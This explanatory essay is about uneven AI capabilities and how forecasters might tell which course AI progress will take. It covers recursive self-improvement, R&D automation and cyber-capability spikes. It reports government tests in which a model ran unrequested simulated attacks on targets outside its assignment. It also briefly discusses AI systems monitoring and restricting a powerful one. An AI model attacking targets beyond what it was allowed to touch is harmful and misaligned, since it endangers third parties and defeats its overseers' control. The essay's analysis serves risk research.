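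Ethan Mollick, writing on One Useful Thing, uses an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes to explain why developers concentrate on particular weaknesses. Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a *reverse salient*, after the part of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. Solving such a problem enables every use it was blocking. In Mollick's example, better image generation improved presentations, documents and other visual work at the same time.

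Suppose a job has six steps, and AI succeeds at five of them 95% of the time but at the sixth only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, AI completes the whole job 7.7% of the time. Perfecting the five strong steps would raise that only to 10%, whereas raising the weak step to 95% would raise it to 74%. Now suppose that 40 such jobs share this weak step and that firms hand a job to AI once it succeeds 70% of the time. All 40 jobs would reach that threshold at the same time, so the number of jobs handed to AI would show no progress for a long time and then jump.

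A forecaster can list the uses that each weakness blocks. A weakness that blocks many valuable uses will attract developers' attention, while one that blocks a single low-value use may last for years. Mollick suggests memory, learning on the job and physical action as the next weaknesses that developers might fix. He expects many sudden advances of this kind, each leaving other tasks that still need people.

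This treatment may not fix some weaknesses. A field may have no grader that stays accurate once a model trains against it. Poor long-term memory is a different problem because it affects every field at once. Wiblin notes that a new employee gets much better over the first few months in a job, while an AI model levels off quickly, and that he saw little progress on this in 2025. If developers can't solve it, AI models could reach the level of a capable newcomer in one field after another and then stop improving.

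### Ability transfers broadly

The third course requires different kinds of intellectual work to share abilities, such as keeping track of a long argument, and training in one field to strengthen those abilities in a form that works elsewhere. The best precedent is an earlier stage of training, in which developers taught models to follow instructions and be helpful. According to Wiblin, that training generalised "shockingly well" to almost everything users ask for, so developers didn't have to teach each kind of request separately.

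The precedent may be misleading, though. A model that has read millions of letters may already be able to write one, so instruction training only has to teach it to do so when asked. Planning a winning lawsuit may require skills the model doesn't yet have. In the training experiments, transfer was also partial and varied greatly between fields. But those experiments used small models, and larger ones may transfer more.

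### AI research removes the remaining weaknesses

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. The fourth course requires AI to do much of the work of AI research, and its contribution has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The improvements also have to reach the fields where AI is weak.

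Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the first of these. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to classify its work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came in the next five months. None of the measured work was at AL5.

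The index measures how people and AI divide the work, but not how much faster it gets done. In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two findings are compatible. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

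Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating on its own, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. The condition is that the product of three effects is greater than 1:

feedback strength = return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

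The calculation goes like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the paper's units, the effect of better algorithms on AI is 6.5.
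3. The product therefore reaches 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.
4. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The feedback strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. If an outside source increases research effort by 1%, the resulting improvement in AI adds a further 0.59%, then another 0.34%, and so on, with the total approaching 2.4%. Feedback of this strength amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

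That conclusion is fragile because it depends on uncertain growth rates. One estimate cited in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%. The companies don't publish the spending figures that would show how fast effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and say that the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the effect of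 better models on the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

Even feedback stronger than 1 might not last. Suppose training requires two processes, each of which takes half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that friction will slow the loop, because adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more repetition and waste. The article's forecast is for progress closer to linear than exponential.

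The most important doubt is whether fields where AI is weak would benefit at all. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that AI research needs from the "broad" ones that the wider economy needs. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development, so it could accelerate AI research, mathematics and programming while remaining poor at most other work. Better algorithms might let a model learn a field from fewer examples, but they wouldn't give it access to private medical records or shorten a clinical trial.

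### What each course would change

The table gives the likely consequences if one course dominated for several years.

| Course | Jobs | Research | Costs | Safety | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to checkable fields | Firms automate checkable tasks, and most mixed jobs remain | Mathematics and software speed up most | Fall mainly for software and computing | Dangers concentrate in checkable skills such as hacking | AI companies and firms that mainly produce software |
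| Fields follow one by one | Sudden changes in one occupation after another | Fields with good data go first | Fall in each field after spending on data and graders | The order in which abilities arrive matters most | Owners of data, expert graders and firms that adapt quickly |
| Broad transfer | Little change at first, then rapid replacement in many occupations | All desk research speeds up, and experiments become the bottleneck | Fall for most work done on a computer | Models become able to carry out complex plans | Companies with the best general models |
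| AI research removes weaknesses | As with broad transfer, but with less warning | AI research speeds up first | Fall quickly where computing is available | Less time to test each model before the next | Whoever controls the leading models and their computing |

The entries on jobs for the first and third courses follow a hypothesis by Morris and colleagues, who suggest that a very uneven system complements workers because people still have an advantage where the AI is weak. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than a person for the same quality of work. Firms could then replace people quickly and in large numbers, so a period without job losses is weak evidence against the third course.

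Firms can also change the jobs. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey argues that AI brings limited gains in a job that mixes tasks it does well with tasks it does badly. This gives firms a reason to split such jobs up. A law firm might separate document search, which AI does well, from negotiation, and give the search to AI. Some mixed jobs could then disappear under the first course even if AI never learned to negotiate.

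Savings also depend on what the AI costs to run. Wiblin said in January 2026 that some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a software engineer, because they spend so long thinking. At that price, using an AI that matches a person saves time but not money.

The fourth course would concentrate power most. In one Anthropic scenario, summarised by The Decoder, people still direct the research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government or competitor without access to such AI systems would find it very hard to keep up. Under the second course, more organisations would have bargaining power, because a hospital group or a publisher may own data that an AI company needs. Toner thinks continued unevenness will favour new firms, which have fewer old procedures to change when they adopt AI.

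### Whether unevenness lasts

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for a long time, even if it ends up better than people at most or all tasks. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but intense hot and cold spots last through much of the process. She thinks forecasters focus too much on the end point and too little on the order in which abilities arrive, even though that order affects who gains or loses power along the way.

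Her example of the opposite view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It plots the growth of computing and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student. The line then continues straight up to an automated AI researcher. These labels leave out how uneven a model's abilities can be. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination no high school student has. The chart could still be right about its end point, because a system doesn't need every human ability to do AI research.

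The writer Tomas Pueyo gives a better argument that unevenness will stop mattering. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes his sketch, in which human ability is a fixed circle and AI is an irregular blob growing inside it. The blob eventually covers nearly the whole circle, and almost all of its still-ragged edge then lies outside the human range. At that point, even an AI's weaker abilities can exceed those of any person.

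We can check the argument using time horizons. Suppose AI has a 16-hour horizon in a strong field and a 15-minute horizon in a weak one, a 64-fold gap, or six doublings. The weak field's horizon will reach 16 hours in 24 months if it doubles every four months, or in 42 months if it doubles every seven.

A weak field can reach the human standard while falling further behind a strong one. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours in the strong field and 15 minutes in the weak one, and the human standard is an eight-hour task. If task length doubles every four months in the strong field and every seven in the weak one, the weak field would reach eight hours after five doublings, or 35 months. By then the strong field would have reached about 6,900 hours, and the ratio between the two would have risen from 64 to about 860. The weak field would have to improve faster than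 the strong one to become equal. If it doubled every two months and the strong one every four, it would catch up in 24 months.

Pueyo's argument therefore works for any weakness that keeps shrinking, however slowly, but not for one that doesn't shrink. The data scientist Colin Fraser answered Pueyo with a drawing of AI as a star whose points get longer while the gaps between them stay deep. Mollick takes a similar view. He writes that AI without lasting memory, for example, would struggle with many human tasks even while it was superhuman at others.

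The evidence is mixed. The Algorithmic Bridge uses ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as examples of deep gaps, but scores on both have since risen steeply. Memory fits Fraser's drawing better, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and Epoch AI's later board-game results also support the fit. Morris and colleagues mention that a sufficiently advanced AI could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses, although they expect unevenness to last.

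### A narrow spike and a rising floor

Cyber capability in 2026 is the clearest example of a dangerous spike. In February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in this area for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the next level up, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The same model failed most of its robot tests. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. So even if AI stays strong only in fields where results can be checked, its abilities can include very dangerous skills.

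Morris and colleagues warn about a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use that ability safely. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give this concern some support. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulations run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

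A rising floor, meaning improvement in a model's general ability, creates a different danger. Suppose an attack has five independent steps. A model that succeeds at one step 99% of the time and at each of the others 20% of the time completes the whole attack about 0.16% of the time. A model that succeeds at every step 60% of the time completes it about 8% of the time, about 50 times as often. But the first model is more useful to a criminal who can do the other four steps without help, because it succeeds at the remaining step 99% of the time instead of 60%.

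A spike in one ability mainly helps people who already have the other skills a plan requires, while a higher floor makes it easier for a model, or an unskilled person using one, to carry out the whole plan. Companies' safety frameworks mostly look for spikes in particular dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking the floor as well, because complex attacks combine several abilities and a higher floor makes new spikes more likely. Tracking only the floor would be worse than the current focus on spikes, since a sudden spike in finding software flaws could put power grids or banks at risk before defenders were ready.

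Toner concludes that if AI stays uneven, developers may be able to use other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful one they don't fully trust. She also concludes that people who want AI to help with cyber defence, biological defence or safety research should work on those uses now, since general progress may not reach them in time. The case for starting now is strongest under the second course, where someone has to build the data and graders for each field.

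### Signs of each course and a worked update

A forecaster can look for these signs:

| Course | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to checkable fields | Private tests in other fields stay flat despite serious work on data and graders | Scores rise in fields with no reliable grader |
| Fields follow one by one | A field improves soon after developers build data or a grader for it, while similar fields don't | Fields that nobody worked on improve just as fast |
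| Broad transfer | Training in one field raises scores on private tests in unrelated fields, compared with a control | The control improves just as much |
| AI research removes weaknesses | Progress speeds up without faster growth in staff or computing, and weak fields benefit | AI does more of the research, but the pace doesn't change |

The speed of progress alone is a poor sign of the fourth course. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and a company can progress quickly with a number below 1, for example by buying far more chips. Better signs are the strength of the feedback, how well an improvement carries over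 to the next model, how long each development cycle takes, and how fast further progress gets harder.

Updating a forecast means multiplying each course's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the new evidence if that course is correct, and then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a company trains a model further on mathematics alone, and the model then gains 10 points more than a control on unpublished legal tasks, graded by lawyers who don't know which model wrote each answer. The numbers below are illustrative.

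| Course | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to checkable fields | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Fields follow one by one | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Broad transfer | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% |

The likelihood for broad transfer is only 0.6 because law could be an exception even if ability transfers to most fields. The likelihoods for the other two courses aren't zero, because legal material could have got into the training data, or the result could be chance.

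If the gain hadn't appeared, the likelihoods would be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the posteriors would be about 40%, 42% and 18%. A forecaster who would raise the probability of broad transfer after a gain has to lower it if a fair test finds none.

Without the control, a rise in the legal score would be likely under all three courses, because the company might have improved the model's legal work separately. With likelihoods of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the posteriors would be 25%, 40% and 35%, close to the priors. Several legal tests of the same model count as little more than one piece of evidence, because whatever raised one score probably affected the others. Multiplying by the likelihoods again for each test would make the forecaster far too confident.

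### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts give a date for one milestone, which reveals little about which course AI will take. Wiblin reports that at the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033. By late July 2026, the date on Metaculus's own list of questions was October 2032. Two people could agree on that date while one expects broad transfer between fields and the other expects a long series of separate improvements.

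Forecasts for a single field can be more informative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher looks back at predictions made on 14 January 2026. The median forecast was that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The researcher then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure it.

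One reason for the higher guess is that people can usually divide long projects into shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might split a much larger project and assign the pieces to others. The forecast for software could therefore have been too low, but that wouldn't be evidence about fields such as event planning. Faster progress in software would widen its lead over weaker fields unless they sped up too.

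The same researcher gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. Planned Obsolescence describes full automation as much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI was still worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity. Anthropic's index is consistent with that caution, since the company had no fully autonomous research in August.

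According to Wiblin, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, left the difficulty of finding further improvements out of its first model. Including it in a later version moved the forecast dates back by one to two years. He also considers the period from 2028 to 2032 especially important, because by its end AI may use so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that these inputs can't keep growing at the present rate. If AI still lags in some fields by then, those fields would have to catch up while computing grew more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues' feedback estimate of 0.59 makes that slowdown more important, because when feedback is below 1, sustained growth depends on outside inputs continuing to increase.
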